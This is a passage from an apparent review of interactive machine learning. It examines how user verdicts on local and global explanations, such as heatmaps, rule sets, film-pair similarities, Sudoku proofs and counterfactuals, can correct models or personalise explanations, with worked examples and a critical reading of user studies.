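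*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) points to a different problem. A slight change to an image can produce a very different explanation, so a penalty based on the explanation is an unreliable training signal.

A better heatmap after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the correction worked. Developers should instead run the marker-swapping test DeGrave and colleagues used on the retrained model. They should also run it before retraining, in case the fault is in the explainer.

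### What to do with a bare rejection

CAIPI needs input on which parts of the image to alter, and the penalty needs a value of A for each pixel. A radiologist who only clicks "reject" provides neither. Suppose the heatmap highlights the marker, a rib and the cloudy lung. The rejection means something is wrong, but treating all three as irrelevant would teach the model to ignore the disease.

The simplest solution is to ask a follow-up question, such as "Which of these highlighted areas should not count?" The radiologist could click on the marker, which would give the software the information that either method needs. This question is most useful after a weak acceptance, because after a full rejection the corrected label already gives the model something to learn from.

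Free-text comments in the study by Ghai and colleagues show what people might say if the software let them answer in their own words. The 12 people who saw explanations wrote 258 comments about them, and about 45% were too vague to use. In 81 of the other 142, people asked for a feature to count for more or less, as in "marital status should be weighted somewhat less". In another 28, they asked the model to remove a feature, add one or reverse its effect. In most of the rest, they ranked features, discussed how features work together or expressed confusion about the model's logic. People who commented on specific features usually mentioned only one.

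Most of these people did not want the model to ignore a feature altogether, but CAIPI and the penalty, as described above, accept only that kind of correction. If the software treated "count marriage less" as "marriage is irrelevant", it would overcorrect. EluciDebug, an email sorter described in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, lets people raise or lower the weight of individual words because its model is simple enough for users to adjust directly. For a neural network, the follow-up question could offer "should count less" as well as "should not count", and the software could apply a weaker penalty when someone chooses the first.

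Asking after every rejection would soon annoy people, so the software also needs a way to decide when the answer is worth the effort. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) reported no known research on that question.

#### Training a model that uses different evidence

If the user can't or won't answer, the software could train a different model and ask again. Ross and colleagues' "find-another-explanation" method doesn't need anyone to mark features. The software trains a model, finds the inputs that most influenced it, marks them as irrelevant and trains another model with a penalty for relying on them. It can repeat this several times and then show an expert the resulting models, which may be about equally accurate but rely on different evidence.

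Ross and colleagues designed the method for cases where nobody has marked any features, but it would also suit a radiologist who can recognise a bad reason without explaining what is wrong with it. On the digits with grey squares, the second model was already about as accurate as a network trained on ordinary digits, but later models sometimes used the squares again. On a set of online discussion posts, the models' test accuracy was unstable. The method discards good evidence along with bad, so if the first X-ray model relied on both the marker and the lung, the second would have to avoid both.

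#### Explanations that people can reject one part at a time

Developers can also design the explanation so that a simple rejection is specific enough. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) studies models that first score an image for concepts people can understand, then use only those scores to choose a label. A bird classifier might have concepts such as "webbed feet" and "beach". An expert decides whether to keep or remove each concept, so rejecting "beach" identifies exactly what is wrong.

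Removing the concept isn't always enough, because other concepts may carry some of the same information. The model may also have relied on "beach" so heavily that it works badly without that concept. Enouen and Galhotra therefore use the rejection to retrain the model in three steps.

First, the software scores every training image for the rejected concept. It then gives more weight to images that break the usual pattern, such as a waterbird on grass, and less to those that follow it, such as a waterbird on a beach. To set these weights, it shuffles the labels to break their connection with the concept, then trains a second model to tell the shuffled data from the real data. If p is the estimated probability that an image's concept score and label came from the shuffled data, the image's weight is p ÷ (1 − p). A waterbird on grass might have a p of 0.8 and a weight of 4, while one on a beach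 might have a p of 0.4 and a weight of 0.67. Finally, the software alters some of the images that follow the usual pattern, for example by mixing a picture of bamboo into a picture of a waterbird on water.

This improved accuracy on the worst-performing group of images by up to 26% compared with the original model. The method assumes that a rejected concept is irrelevant to the whole task, so it can't directly handle a concept that is misleading for one bird but informative for another.

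### Learning from pairs of films

Recommender systems have a similar problem with vague rejections. *ELIXIR* (Ghazimatin and Saha Roy, 2021) gives the example of Alice, whose recommender suggests *Fight Club* because she liked *Seven Years in Tibet* (which also stars Brad Pitt), *The Prestige* (which also has a surprise ending) and *Pulp Fiction* (which is also violent). Alice likes Brad Pitt and surprise endings but dislikes violence, and she enjoyed *Pulp Fiction* for other reasons.

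If she rejects *Fight Club*, her feedback gives no reason. If she rejects the whole explanation, she seems to contradict herself, because she liked all three films in it. With ELIXIR, she instead says whether she likes what *Fight Club* has in common with each of the other films. She can say yes for the first two and no for *Pulp Fiction*, without naming the violence. If she likes *Fight Club* overall, this is a weak acceptance, because she accepts the recommendation but rejects one of the reasons for it.

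The system represents each film as a list of numbers and measures how similar two films are by the cosine of the angle between their lists. A cosine of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. ELIXIR learns a shift for each user, which it adds to the list for every film. It looks for the shift that makes this total as small as possible:

total = average of [F × (old similarity − new similarity)] + γ × (size of the shift)²

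F is +1 for a pair whose similarity the user likes and −1 for one whose similarity they dislike. A good shift therefore brings liked pairs closer and moves disliked pairs apart. The setting γ discourages large shifts.

Suppose the lists contain just four features and the shift subtracts 1 from violence. The table shows the numbers before and after the shift.

| Film | Brad Pitt | Violence | Mountains | Dark comedy |
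|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fight Club* | 1 | 1 → 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Seven Years in Tibet* | 1 | 0 → −1 | 1 | 0 |
| *Pulp Fiction* | 0 | 1 → 0 | 0 | 1 |

Before the shift, *Fight Club* has a similarity of 0.50 with each of the other two films. Afterwards, its similarity is 0.58 with *Seven Years in Tibet* and 0 with *Pulp Fiction*. The average in the formula is (−0.08 − 0.50) ÷ 2 = −0.29, compared with 0 if nothing changes. The penalty would normally make the shift smaller than this. The system then uses the new similarities to choose films for Alice, so violence is less likely to count in a film's favour. In the real system, the lists contain 20 numbers that the software learns from film tags, without neat names such as "violence".

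A user can judge only a tiny share of the possible pairs of films, so ELIXIR also applies each verdict to similar pairs.

#### Did the pairs improve the recommendations?

Ghazimatin and Saha Roy tested the system on 25 computer science students. Each student listed 50 films they liked and received 30 recommendations. They rated each recommendation, then said whether they liked its similarity to five films that explained it and to five of the least similar films from their own list. The system used this feedback to make new recommendations, which the students also rated. They then did the same for books. The table gives the share of the top five new recommendations that the students liked.

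| Feedback that the system used | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the recommendations only | 0.368 | 0.336 |
| One explaining pair for each recommendation | 0.592 | 0.528 |
| Three explaining pairs for each recommendation | 0.568 | 0.536 |
| Five explaining pairs for each recommendation | 0.512 | 0.600 |

With one pair for each recommendation, the students liked about three of the top five films, compared with fewer than two when the system used only their ratings. Both versions used 30 judgments from each student, so the improvement didn't come from collecting more feedback. All the improvements in the table were statistically significant.

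It is less clear that the explanations caused the improvement. When the system used the five least similar films instead of the five explaining films, the students liked 50.4% of the top five recommendations, compared with 51.2% for the explaining films. The explaining films had a larger advantage when the system combined pairs with ordinary ratings (54.4% against 48.8%). Ghazimatin and Saha Roy conclude that explanations are essential, but their significance tests compared each version only with ordinary ratings. Much of the benefit may come from asking about pairs of films, whether or not one explains the other.

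The comparison with ordinary ratings was also somewhat unfair. This type of recommender can learn only from films that a user likes, so it discarded the students' negative ratings, whereas ELIXIR could use both likes and dislikes of pairs. A recommender that also learns from disliked films might gain less from the extra questions.

The main rating stage took each student about ten hours for films and another ten for books, or nearly two minutes per judgment, though Ghazimatin and Saha Roy describe the feedback as easy to give. Collecting feedback on only one pair for each recommendation would be much more practical, since it requires only 30 of the 300 pair judgments.

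ELIXIR can also act on Alice's answer straight away, because she is the best authority on whether she likes violent films. But a radiologist's correction can be mistaken, so a hospital should check it before retraining the classifier.

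## How does judging an account of the whole model differ from judging one decision?

A radiologist who accepts a set of rules describing the classifier accepts a policy for every film, including kinds of film they haven't thought about. The rules usually only approximate the model, and they have to be accurate for more films than a heatmap does. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines a local explanation as one that is close to the model for inputs near the case in question, and a global explanation as one that is close for all the inputs that matter to the task.

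### What a verdict on a rule set covers

In *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso describe a global explainer as software that looks for the readable model with the lowest total of

disagreement with the original model + λ × complexity

where λ sets how much simplicity counts. Their explanations usually had between 5 and 30 rules. The rules' agreement with the model usually stayed above 0.8 on the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A reader can't tell from the rules alone where they depart from the model. This problem doesn't arise in Query-by-Browsing, which displays the model itself.

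A single verdict on a whole set of rules is hard to interpret because it covers many claims. Suppose each of 20 rules has a 95% chance of being sound, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are sound is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A reader who rejects any set containing an unsound rule would reject nearly two-thirds of such sets, even though 19 out of 20 rules are sound on average.

Acceptance is ambiguous too, because the reader may not have checked every rule. In a user study for *RuleMatrix* (2018), a tool that displays rules as an interactive grid, participants spent almost 15 minutes on average on 12 tasks with a list of 20 rules. One participant had trouble understanding that all the conditions in a rule must hold at once. Someone who accepts such a list after 30 seconds has probably judged only its general appearance.

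### Judging one rule at a time

Users can instead judge each rule separately. Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano (2024) tested this in *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances*, using a system that trains text classifiers. The system asks an expert to label a text, then proposes rules that would give that text the same label. For a news story about India's development, labelled "World", it proposed three rules. The expert accepted "prime minister" and a political topic as signs of world news, but rejected the word "international", which also appears in business stories. A single verdict on all three rules would not have shown which one the expert rejected.

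Each accepted rule labels every text it covers, so one verdict can replace many labels. Across six datasets, classifiers trained with 50 labels and 50 verdicts on rules had an average F1 score of 0.828, compared with 0.761 for those trained with 100 labels. On average, verdicts on rules were still worth collecting if each took up to 5.2 times as much effort as a label.

However, the expert was a program that accepted a rule if the rule was right for a large enough share of the texts it covered. To check this, the program used the correct labels for all those texts, which a real expert wouldn't have. The rules were also proposals for labelling data, so accepting one meant only that it was usually true. That wouldn't be enough for a rule meant to explain a model, because such a rule can be true of the world and still misdescribe the model.

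*Decision Rule Elicitation for Domain Adaptation* (2021) asked 10 people to write rules for classifying texts. In most subject areas, the resulting models were more accurate than models that had received labels. Less experienced participants tended to write overcomplicated rules and often changed them.

A user who judges each rule separately can miss faults in how the rules combine. A radiologist might accept both "cloudy patch, therefore pneumonia" and "old scar, therefore healthy", but an X-ray could show both a patch and a scar, and the rules would then conflict. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* notes that systems that learn from rules need a way to resolve such conflicts.

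### How many local explanations would reveal a rare flaw?

The main argument for global explanations is that a reviewer may never see a rare flaw by looking at individual decisions. Suppose the X-ray classifier relies on the marker for 2% of films, and a radiologist reviews heatmaps for randomly chosen films. Each heatmap has a 98% chance of not showing the flaw, so

chance of seeing the flaw at least once in n heatmaps = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

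For 50 heatmaps, this is about 64%. The radiologist would need 149 heatmaps for a 95% chance.

Even these figures are optimistic, because the radiologist also has to recognise the flaw. If they notice it only half the time, the chance of catching it in 50 heatmaps falls to 39%, and they would need 299 heatmaps for a 95% chance. They might also dismiss a single odd heatmap as a fluke, and the chance that the flaw appears at least twice in 50 heatmaps is only 26%.

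A global explanation could reveal the flaw in a single rule, "marker present, therefore pneumonia", but it could also omit that rule. Suppose adding the rule would reduce disagreement with the model by 0.02. The explainer will include it if λ, the penalty for each extra rule, is 0.01, but will drop it if λ is 0.03. The remaining rules could still match the model on 98% of films.

A rule set can even match every output of the model and still hide the flaw, because the explainer compares outputs, not reasons. For example, a classifier might diagnose pneumonia by looking only at a marker on the film. If the films with the marker are exactly the films that show a cloudy lung, the rule "cloudy lung, therefore pneumonia" will match every output, and a radiologist would gladly accept it.

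### Learning from mistakes that people find in the rules

The calculation above assumes that the reviewer sees random cases, but many interactive systems don't choose cases at random. CAIPI, for example, usually selects cases where the model is uncertain. If the model is confident about its mistakes, CAIPI will rarely show them to the user, and the cases the user does see will make the model look better than it is. Popordanoska and colleagues call this narrative bias.

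Their remedy is to let the person choose the cases, guided by a global explanation. The software trains a model, fits a small decision tree to it and shows the tree's rules alongside the cases each rule covers. The person then looks for a mistake, either by scanning the cases or by finding a bad rule and supplying a counterexample. The software adds the corrected example to the training data, retrains the model and produces new rules.

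They compared this method with two kinds of active learning and with a method in which people search for examples without seeing any explanation. It succeeded most clearly on artificial data, where 100 red points lay in 25 small clusters among 941 blue points. Active learning kept selecting points from red clusters it had already found, and after 140 questions it was still missing others. The average F1 score was 0.70 with global explanations and at most 0.55 with the other three methods.

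The results on real data were less consistent. The new method had the best average F1 score, or tied for it, on 8 of 15 datasets. The researchers then added clusters of serious mistakes to the same datasets, which should have favoured global explanations, and the method came first or tied on 7 of 15. These results are respectable in a comparison of four methods, but they don't show a general advantage.

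The new method also did much better on the researchers' measure of narrative bias, which subtracts the model's performance on all cases from its performance on the cases shown. This result was almost guaranteed, because people using the method are asked to pick out mistakes, and the cases they choose can hardly make the model look good.

In these experiments, a program with access to all the correct labels replaced the human supervisor and picked the worst rule about 90% of the time. Performance was similar when the program picked it only 50–80% of the time, so the method may tolerate some inattention. But a real supervisor would also have to understand the rules and know which cases were wrong.

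### Editing curves and rules

People who know what is wrong with a global explanation could correct it directly. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built a tool for editing generalized additive models, which give each feature its own curve and add up the results:

score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + ...

These curves are the model, so they describe it exactly, and changing a curve directly changes the predictions.

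In a model that predicts deaths from pneumonia, the curve of predicted risk by age dropped suddenly after 100, to about the risk of someone 30 years younger. A physician and the researchers raised that part of the curve to match the risk for slightly younger patients. In a sample of 5,000 patients, the edit affected 28 and caused two new false alarms, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004. Someone reading local explanations for 50 random patients would have had only about a one in four chance of seeing any of those 28, whereas the drop was easy to see on the curve.

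The same model predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The researchers suspect that asthmatic patients in the data received earlier and more intensive care. The pattern may therefore have been real, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit could have turned away people who needed that care. The team removed the effect of asthma from the model.

Rejecting a global pattern can mean that the pattern is false or that the model shouldn't act on it. Seven data scientists tried the tool on a loan model that gave lower scores to applicants with very little debt. Five said this made sense because such people may have little experience of borrowing, but they disagreed about whether to change it. Two raised the scores, one because they didn't want to punish people for having no debt. A third left the pattern alone, and a fourth wanted to ask finance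 experts first.

Editing is less direct when the explanation only approximates the model. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) explained neural networks with small decision trees that matched about 97% of the networks' predictions, then converted people's edited trees back into networks. The 43 participants worked on predicting income, house prices and heart disease. They received guideline rules drawn from data other than the network's training data, which gave them a reason to disagree with the network.

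| What participants could do | Accuracy on the network's original data | Accuracy on the guideline data |
|---|---|---|
| Read the tree | 78.9% | 49.5% |
| Edit the tree by hand | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Edit it and ask software to improve the edits | 69.9% | 75.7% |

Editing moved the model towards what the participants had been taught, but made it perform considerably worse on the original data. On the guideline data, the averages differed widely between types of editing, but the overall effect of editing type was not statistically significant. Whether editing is worthwhile depends on whether the guideline data or the original data are more like the cases the model will be used on. A mistaken edit to a tree can also do far more damage than a mistaken correction to one heatmap, because it changes the answer for every case that reaches the edited branch.

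Other methods keep the original model. *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (2022) applies people's edited rules on top of the model without retraining it. According to *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, this works as a temporary fix, but results get worse when the edits depart too far from the model. *FROTE* (2022) turns edited rules into artificial training examples and retrains the model, which works better for large changes. It was tested on edits that software made by altering existing rules, so the results don't show how well it handles people's edits.

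### Comparing local and global explanations with users

People's preferences between global and local explanations depend partly on what they want to know. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of experts' requirements under European data protection law, some participants found a global SHAP chart completely unhelpful for understanding a particular decision, while most found a local one helpful to some degree. A global chart doesn't show which features mattered for one applicant.

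*Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations of a model that predicts heart disease on 50 lay participants. Most preferred the global explanations, which listed all the rules for high risk and then named the one that applied to the patient. Participants were therefore choosing a combination of global and local information. They made more errors about which features mattered when explanations were more complex, but complexity didn't significantly change how understandable they thought the explanations were.

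Local and global explanations can also affect users at different times. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, Alam and Mueller (2021) had 80 students play patients whose simulated AI doctor first gave a wrong diagnosis and later corrected it. Local explanations made students more satisfied around the time the diagnosis changed. A global tutorial at the start, which warned that the first diagnosis might be wrong, didn't increase satisfaction at that point, but at the end, students who had seen it were more likely than those without explanations to say they understood why the diagnosis had changed.

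#### Recommendations of research papers

Radensky, Downey and colleagues ran two studies, each with 30 computer science researchers, in *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*. A local explanation listed a few terms that had led the system to recommend a paper, while a global one listed the most important terms for the whole feed. In the first study, people who had both were more confident that they could explain how the system should improve than people who had only one (p = 0.015 against global alone and 0.030 against local alone), but neither difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

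The second study tested whether people could spot irrelevant recommendations and predict which relevant paper the system would wrongly rank low. The type of explanation made no significant difference to either. On one of the two feeds, about misinformation on social media, people with only the global list finished the ranking task faster than people with both explanations. That feed's recommendations were all about coronavirus, and the word "covid" in the list revealed this. There was no such difference on the other feed, which neglected gender diversity, perhaps because a missing term is harder to notice than one that doesn't belong. These speed results are weak evidence, since a follow-up study with time limits did not support them.

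#### When a global explanation is worth the effort

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) also found conflicting results. In some studies, global explanations improved understanding and discouraged excessive trust, but in others they only added work. They tended to help with tasks such as predicting whether someone will reoffend, where people can't easily see how the data lead to the prediction. They helped less when people could check the answer by reading a text.

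Understanding a model better may not help people catch its mistakes. In *Why not both?* (2023), participants shown explanations that included global feature importance predicted the model's output better than those who saw only its predictions, but they were no better at detecting the model's errors.

### Which faults each kind reveals

Assuming the explainer is correct, the two kinds of explanation are suited to different faults.

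| Fault | Local explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A bad reason for this patient's diagnosis | Shows it directly | May not show which rule applied |
| A rare flaw | Shows it only if an affected case comes up | Shows it in one line or leaves it out |
| A feature that counts too much everywhere | Looks like a quirk of one case | Shows the pattern |
| A relevant feature that the model ignores | Easy to overlook | Easy to overlook, though readers can check the full list |

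It therefore makes sense to use global and local explanations together. A reviewer could read the global rules first, then check the local explanations for cases covered by any rule that looks suspicious. To limit the effort, Popordanoska and colleagues suggest working mainly with local explanations and switching to a global one periodically, when the user asks, or when answering the model's queries stops improving it.

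Developers could also use the global explanation to choose which local ones to show. Suppose the rules disagree with the X-ray classifier on 5% of films, including all of the 2% affected by the flaw. If the radiologist reviews only films from that 5%, two in five will show the flaw, and a 95% chance of seeing it will take six heatmaps rather than 149 (1 − 0.6⁶ ≈ 0.95). This fails when the rules and the classifier give the same answer for different reasons, as they would if the marker always accompanied a cloudy lung. Developers still need the marker-swapping test to find such flaws.

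## How can ratings teach an explainer what to show?

A single decision often has more than one correct explanation. Suppose the hospital also has a model that works from a table of findings instead of the film. It predicts pneumonia for a patient who has a fever, a cough, a cloudy patch on one lung and fluid around that lung. The rules "cloudy patch and fever, therefore pneumonia" and "fever and cough, therefore pneumonia" might both match the model's output on every patient so far, yet a doctor may find one much more helpful than the other.

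Developers can use the doctor's verdict to choose which rule to show next, without changing the model. This is a more modest aim than retraining the model, as CAIPI does, or changing the recommendations, as ELIXIR does. It is also safer in one respect, because a doctor's unusual tastes will affect the explanations but not the diagnoses.

### Ranking a few rules to score the rest

Greco, Karolczak and colleagues (2026), in *PREF-XAI*, designed a method that learns a user's taste from one short ranking. It works like this:

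1. The software runs the model on the training cases and replaces their original labels with the model's outputs.
2. It searches those cases for if-then rules. It keeps a rule only if the model gave the same output in every case that meets the rule's conditions.
3. For a new case, it collects the rules that apply to the case and agree with the model's output. There may be dozens.
4. The user ranks a few of these rules from most to least interesting.
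5. The software works out what weights would produce that ranking, then uses them to score all the rules that apply. It shows the user the rules with the highest scores, and the user can rank more rules if the result is unsatisfactory.

The score of a rule is

score = weights of the features it mentions + w₁ × support + w₂ × confirmation − w₃ × (number of conditions ÷ largest possible number)

Support is the share of all cases that meet the rule's conditions and have its output. Confirmation is the share of cases with that output that meet the conditions, minus the share of cases without that output that meet them. The last term penalises long rules. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

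The table applies the formula to three invented rules for the pneumonia patient. The model uses four features and reports pneumonia for half of all patients. The doctor has seen only rules A and B and ranked A higher.

| Rule | Support | Confirmation | Score with weights 1 | Score with weights 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cloudy patch and fever | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| B: fever and cough | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
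| C: cloudy patch and fluid | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Weights 1 give 0.4 to the cloudy patch and 0.1 each to fluid, fever, cough, support, confirmation and length. Under these weights, rule A scores 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.40 − 0.1 × (2 ÷ 4) = 0.51. Weights 2 are the same except that the cloudy patch gets 0.2 and fluid gets 0.3. A scores higher than B under both sets, which matches the doctor's preference, but the two sets give different predictions about whether the doctor would prefer C to A.

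Greco and colleagues tried two main ways to settle such cases. One picks the weights that maximise the smallest gap between neighbouring rules in the user's ranking. The other draws 10,000 sets of weights at random from all those that fit the ranking, then averages them. Ranking more rules also helps, because fewer sets of weights will fit.

In an example about a benign breast tumour, a simulated user ranked ten rules. The two rules this user would have liked best were not among the ten, but the software placed them first and third in its list. The test was easy because only five rules in that list were new.

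The software did much worse at identifying why the user liked those rules. It gave no weight to length, which had the largest weight in the simulated user's formula, and it gave confirmation a large weight, most of which should have gone to support. The second mistake was hard to avoid because step 2 removes every rule with an exception, which makes a rule's confirmation equal to its support divided by the share of cases with that output. In the invented example, confirmation is always twice the support, so no ranking could show which of the two the doctor cares about. The learnt weights can predict which rules a user will like, but developers should not treat them as a description of the user's priorities.

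The main experiments used data on bank customers, telecoms customers and applicants for home loans. On average, the averaging method found between 1.3 and 4.6 new rules that it scored above the user's top-ranked rule. The other method found slightly more, but its overall order was usually a little less accurate. Results improved as the user ranked more rules, up to about 12 to 14, and Greco and colleagues recommend 7 to 12 as a compromise between accuracy and effort.

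All these users were simulated. The researchers gave each one random weights and had it rank the rules by the same formula the software was trying to learn. The experiments therefore show that the method can recover tastes that fit its assumptions. A real doctor might like a rule about fever only when it also mentions the lungs, which a sum of separate weights can't express. Doctors might also contradict themselves, and the method can't learn from a ranking that no set of weights can reproduce. The researchers also learnt and tested each user's taste on the same case, so it is unclear whether a doctor who ranks ten rules for one patient would get better explanations for the next.

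### Choosing what to try next

Ranking ten rules is a lot to ask of a busy doctor. Software could instead show one explanation at a time and learn from the doctor's response. But if it always shows the highest-rated explanation so far, it may never discover a better one.

Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler with several machines must choose between playing the one that has paid best and trying others that might pay more. Behrens, Teso and Mottin (2021), in *Bandits for Learning to Explain from Explanations*, applied the idea to a system called EXPLEARN. For each new case, the system chooses a prediction and an explanation, and the user responds with a reward between 0 and 1. EXPLEARN picks the combination with the highest value of

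expected reward + √β × uncertainty

where β sets how much the system favours options it knows little about.

Suppose a heatmap has an expected reward of 0.70 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and a written sentence has an expected reward of 0.60 with an uncertainty of 0.20. If β is 1, the heatmap scores 0.75 and the sentence 0.80, so the system shows the sentence. If more ratings leave the sentence's expected reward at 0.60 but reduce its uncertainty to 0.08, its score falls to 0.68 and the system goes back to showing the heatmap.

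EXPLEARN estimates rewards with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that makes predictions from similar past cases and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Developers have to choose how to measure similarity. If they add the similarity between patients to the similarity between explanations, the system will predict that the same explanation is best for every patient. Multiplying the two avoids this but may require more feedback.

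Under EXPLEARN's mathematical guarantee, its average regret should approach zero as it sees more cases. Regret is the reward a system loses by not choosing the best option. The guarantee holds only if the user's ratings come from a fixed standard plus random noise, so it would not cover a doctor whose taste changes with experience.

Behrens and colleagues tested the system on small artificial images and on 1,372 records of real and forged banknotes. Software calculated the rewards by comparing each explanation with a known correct answer, so no real users took part. Regret fell in all the tests, but on the banknotes it stopped falling after about 60 cases, and random choices also performed fairly well there.

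EXPLEARN is poorly suited to explaining an existing model because it learns the predictions and explanations together. It chooses the combination it predicts the user will reward. This does not ensure that the features in the explanation produced the prediction, although Behrens and colleagues describe the explanations as exact. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping the model fixed and letting the bandit choose only among explanations that have already passed a test of correctness.

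### Comparing explanations of a Sudoku

Correctness is easier to guarantee for logic puzzles. To explain why a Sudoku cell must contain a 6, software can point to some numbers already in the grid and some of the rules about rows, columns and blocks. A solver can prove that the 6 follows from them. Many such proofs exist for the same cell, and some are much easier to follow than others. In one example, a proof with eight numbers and one rule is easier to understand than a shorter proof with four numbers and three rules.

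Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, tried to learn which proofs people prefer. Their software gives each proof a cost by counting features, such as the numbers and rules it uses, and multiplying each count by a weight. The user sees two proofs and picks one or expresses no preference. After a choice, the software updates each weight:

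new weight = old weight + learning rate × (count in the rejected proof − count in the chosen proof)

Suppose both weights start at 1, so the proof with eight numbers and one rule costs 9 and the proof with four numbers and three rules costs 7. The user picks the first proof. With a learning rate of 0.2, the weight for numbers becomes 1 + 0.2 × (4 − 8) = 0.2, and the weight for rules becomes 1 + 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 1.4. The chosen proof now costs 3 and the rejected one costs 5. The real software uses more features and rescales the counts so that features with large numbers don't dominate.

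The software also has to choose which pairs to show. An earlier method, the Choice Perceptron, often paired the proof it currently ranked highest with one that was no better in any respect. The user's answer was then obvious, so the software learnt almost nothing from it. Foschini and colleagues' version, MACHOP, requires the second proof to be better in at least one respect. Like EXPLEARN, it also explores, by favouring pairs that differ on features that seem important or that it has rarely tested. With simulated users who answered wrongly 10% of the time, MACHOP reduced the extra cost of the learnt explanations by about 80% compared with the Choice Perceptron.

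Thirty real people then trained both methods. After 10, 30 and 50 comparisons, they chose between each learnt explanation for a new Sudoku and the smallest explanation, which uses the fewest numbers and rules. The table shows how often they preferred the learnt explanation.

| Comparisons used for training | MACHOP | Choice Perceptron |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.2% | 16.2% |
| 30 | 70.7% | 44.8% |
| 50 | 72.6% | 38.8% |

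After ten comparisons, people preferred the smallest explanation to MACHOP's in 52.2% of cases, so a small amount of feedback had made the explanations worse than an untrained default. After 30, they preferred the smallest explanation in only 10.8% of cases, and twenty more comparisons barely changed this. A product that learns this way should probably keep its default explanations until it has enough feedback.

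This study is much better evidence than a simulation, and it shows that people's preferences can carry over from one Sudoku to another. Participants compared the explanations but weren't tested on their understanding, so the study can't show whether they learnt more from the ones they preferred. Sudokus also resemble one another far more than patients do, so preferences may not carry over as well from one patient to another.

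### Fading the words that a reader finds irrelevant

The puzzle software chooses between whole explanations, whereas *Selective Explanations* (Lai and colleagues, 2023) used feedback to choose which parts of an explanation to emphasise. A model judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and LIME highlighted the ten words that had influenced it most. One group of participants looked at ten reviews and agreed or disagreed that each highlighted word was important. Another group saw the reviews without highlights and wrote down the words they considered important.

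The researchers trained a small model on each person's answers to predict which words that person would consider relevant. When the person read new reviews, the software greyed out the highlighted words that this model predicted they would find irrelevant. For example, someone who had dismissed "the" and "camera" would see those words in grey and "dreadful" in full colour.

The study had 118 participants, including a control group that saw ordinary highlights. Both groups with personalised highlights found the AI more useful than the control group did. They also felt they understood the AI better, though this difference was borderline for the group that chose its own words (p = 0.05). Both groups also found the task more mentally demanding, probably because they had to give feedback first.

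Lai and colleagues then tested whether readers could benefit from other people's feedback. They trained a single model for everyone on the majority vote of the participants who had judged highlighted words. In a second study with 161 people, these shared explanations again improved how well people felt they understood the AI, and nobody had to give feedback before using them. This works when people largely agree about what matters, as they probably do about film reviews, but a vote that combined radiologists and patients might suit neither group.

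Greying out words makes the explanation less accurate. When the AI was wrong, the words left in colour gave more support to the correct answer, because people had dismissed many of the words that misled the model. This could help a reader notice the mistake, but the coloured words explain less accurately why the model made it. If software treated the X-ray heatmap in the same way, it would soon grey out the marker for a radiologist who had dismissed it a few times, even if the marker had produced the diagnosis.

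Lai and colleagues greyed out parts of an explanation rather than deleting them, so that readers could still see what had influenced the model. Where correctness is critical, they suggest keeping the original explanation intact and emphasising the relevant parts. They also point out that developers looking for faults need the opposite selection, with emphasis on whatever a person finds surprising. For a radiologist checking the classifier, the marker should be highlighted most strongly.

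### Counterfactuals within the user's limits

Lai and colleagues also suggest selecting explanations by what the reader can change. This matters most for counterfactual explanations, which people often use as advice.

In *FCE*, Suffian, Graziani and colleagues (2022) asked users for feedback both to customise counterfactuals and to evaluate them. Suffian, Alonso-Moral and Bogliolo (2024) developed the customisation further in *Introducing User Feedback-based Counterfactual Explanations (UFCE)*. The user says which features they could change and by how much. The software then searches for similar cases with the desired outcome and tries changing one, two or three features within the user's limits. It chooses which features to change together by measuring how much information each feature gives about the others.

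Suppose an applicant earns £30,000 and says they could earn up to £2,000 more and repay up to £1,500 of debt. The table shows three possible suggestions.

| Suggestion | Would the model approve the loan? | Within the applicant's limits? |
|---|---|---|
| Earn £36,000 | Yes | No |
| Earn £31,000 | No | Yes |
| Earn £31,500 and repay £1,000 | Yes | Yes |

UFCE would offer only the suggestion in the bottom row. If the applicant rejects it because they can't repay £1,000 after all, they can lower the limit and search again. Feedback can't make "earn £31,000" acceptable, because software can run that change through the model and check that the result is still a refusal.

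In tests on five datasets with simulated feedback, UFCE suggested smaller changes to fewer features than two established methods, and its suggestions were more often feasible. Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) then tested UFCE with people in *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*. Participants played a game in which they chose leaves from five plants to feed an alien, and a model predicted whether the diet was healthy. They also set a range for each plant. If the model predicted that the diet was unhealthy, two of the three groups could press a help button for a counterfactual from either UFCE or DiCE, one of the established methods. The third group was a control and had no help.

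The researchers analysed data from 70 of the 101 participants: 24 in the control group, 20 using UFCE and 26 using DiCE. The UFCE group scored highest in the game, followed by the DiCE group, and all differences between groups were statistically significant. Both groups with explanations were better than the control group at identifying which plants mattered, but the two did not differ significantly from each other.

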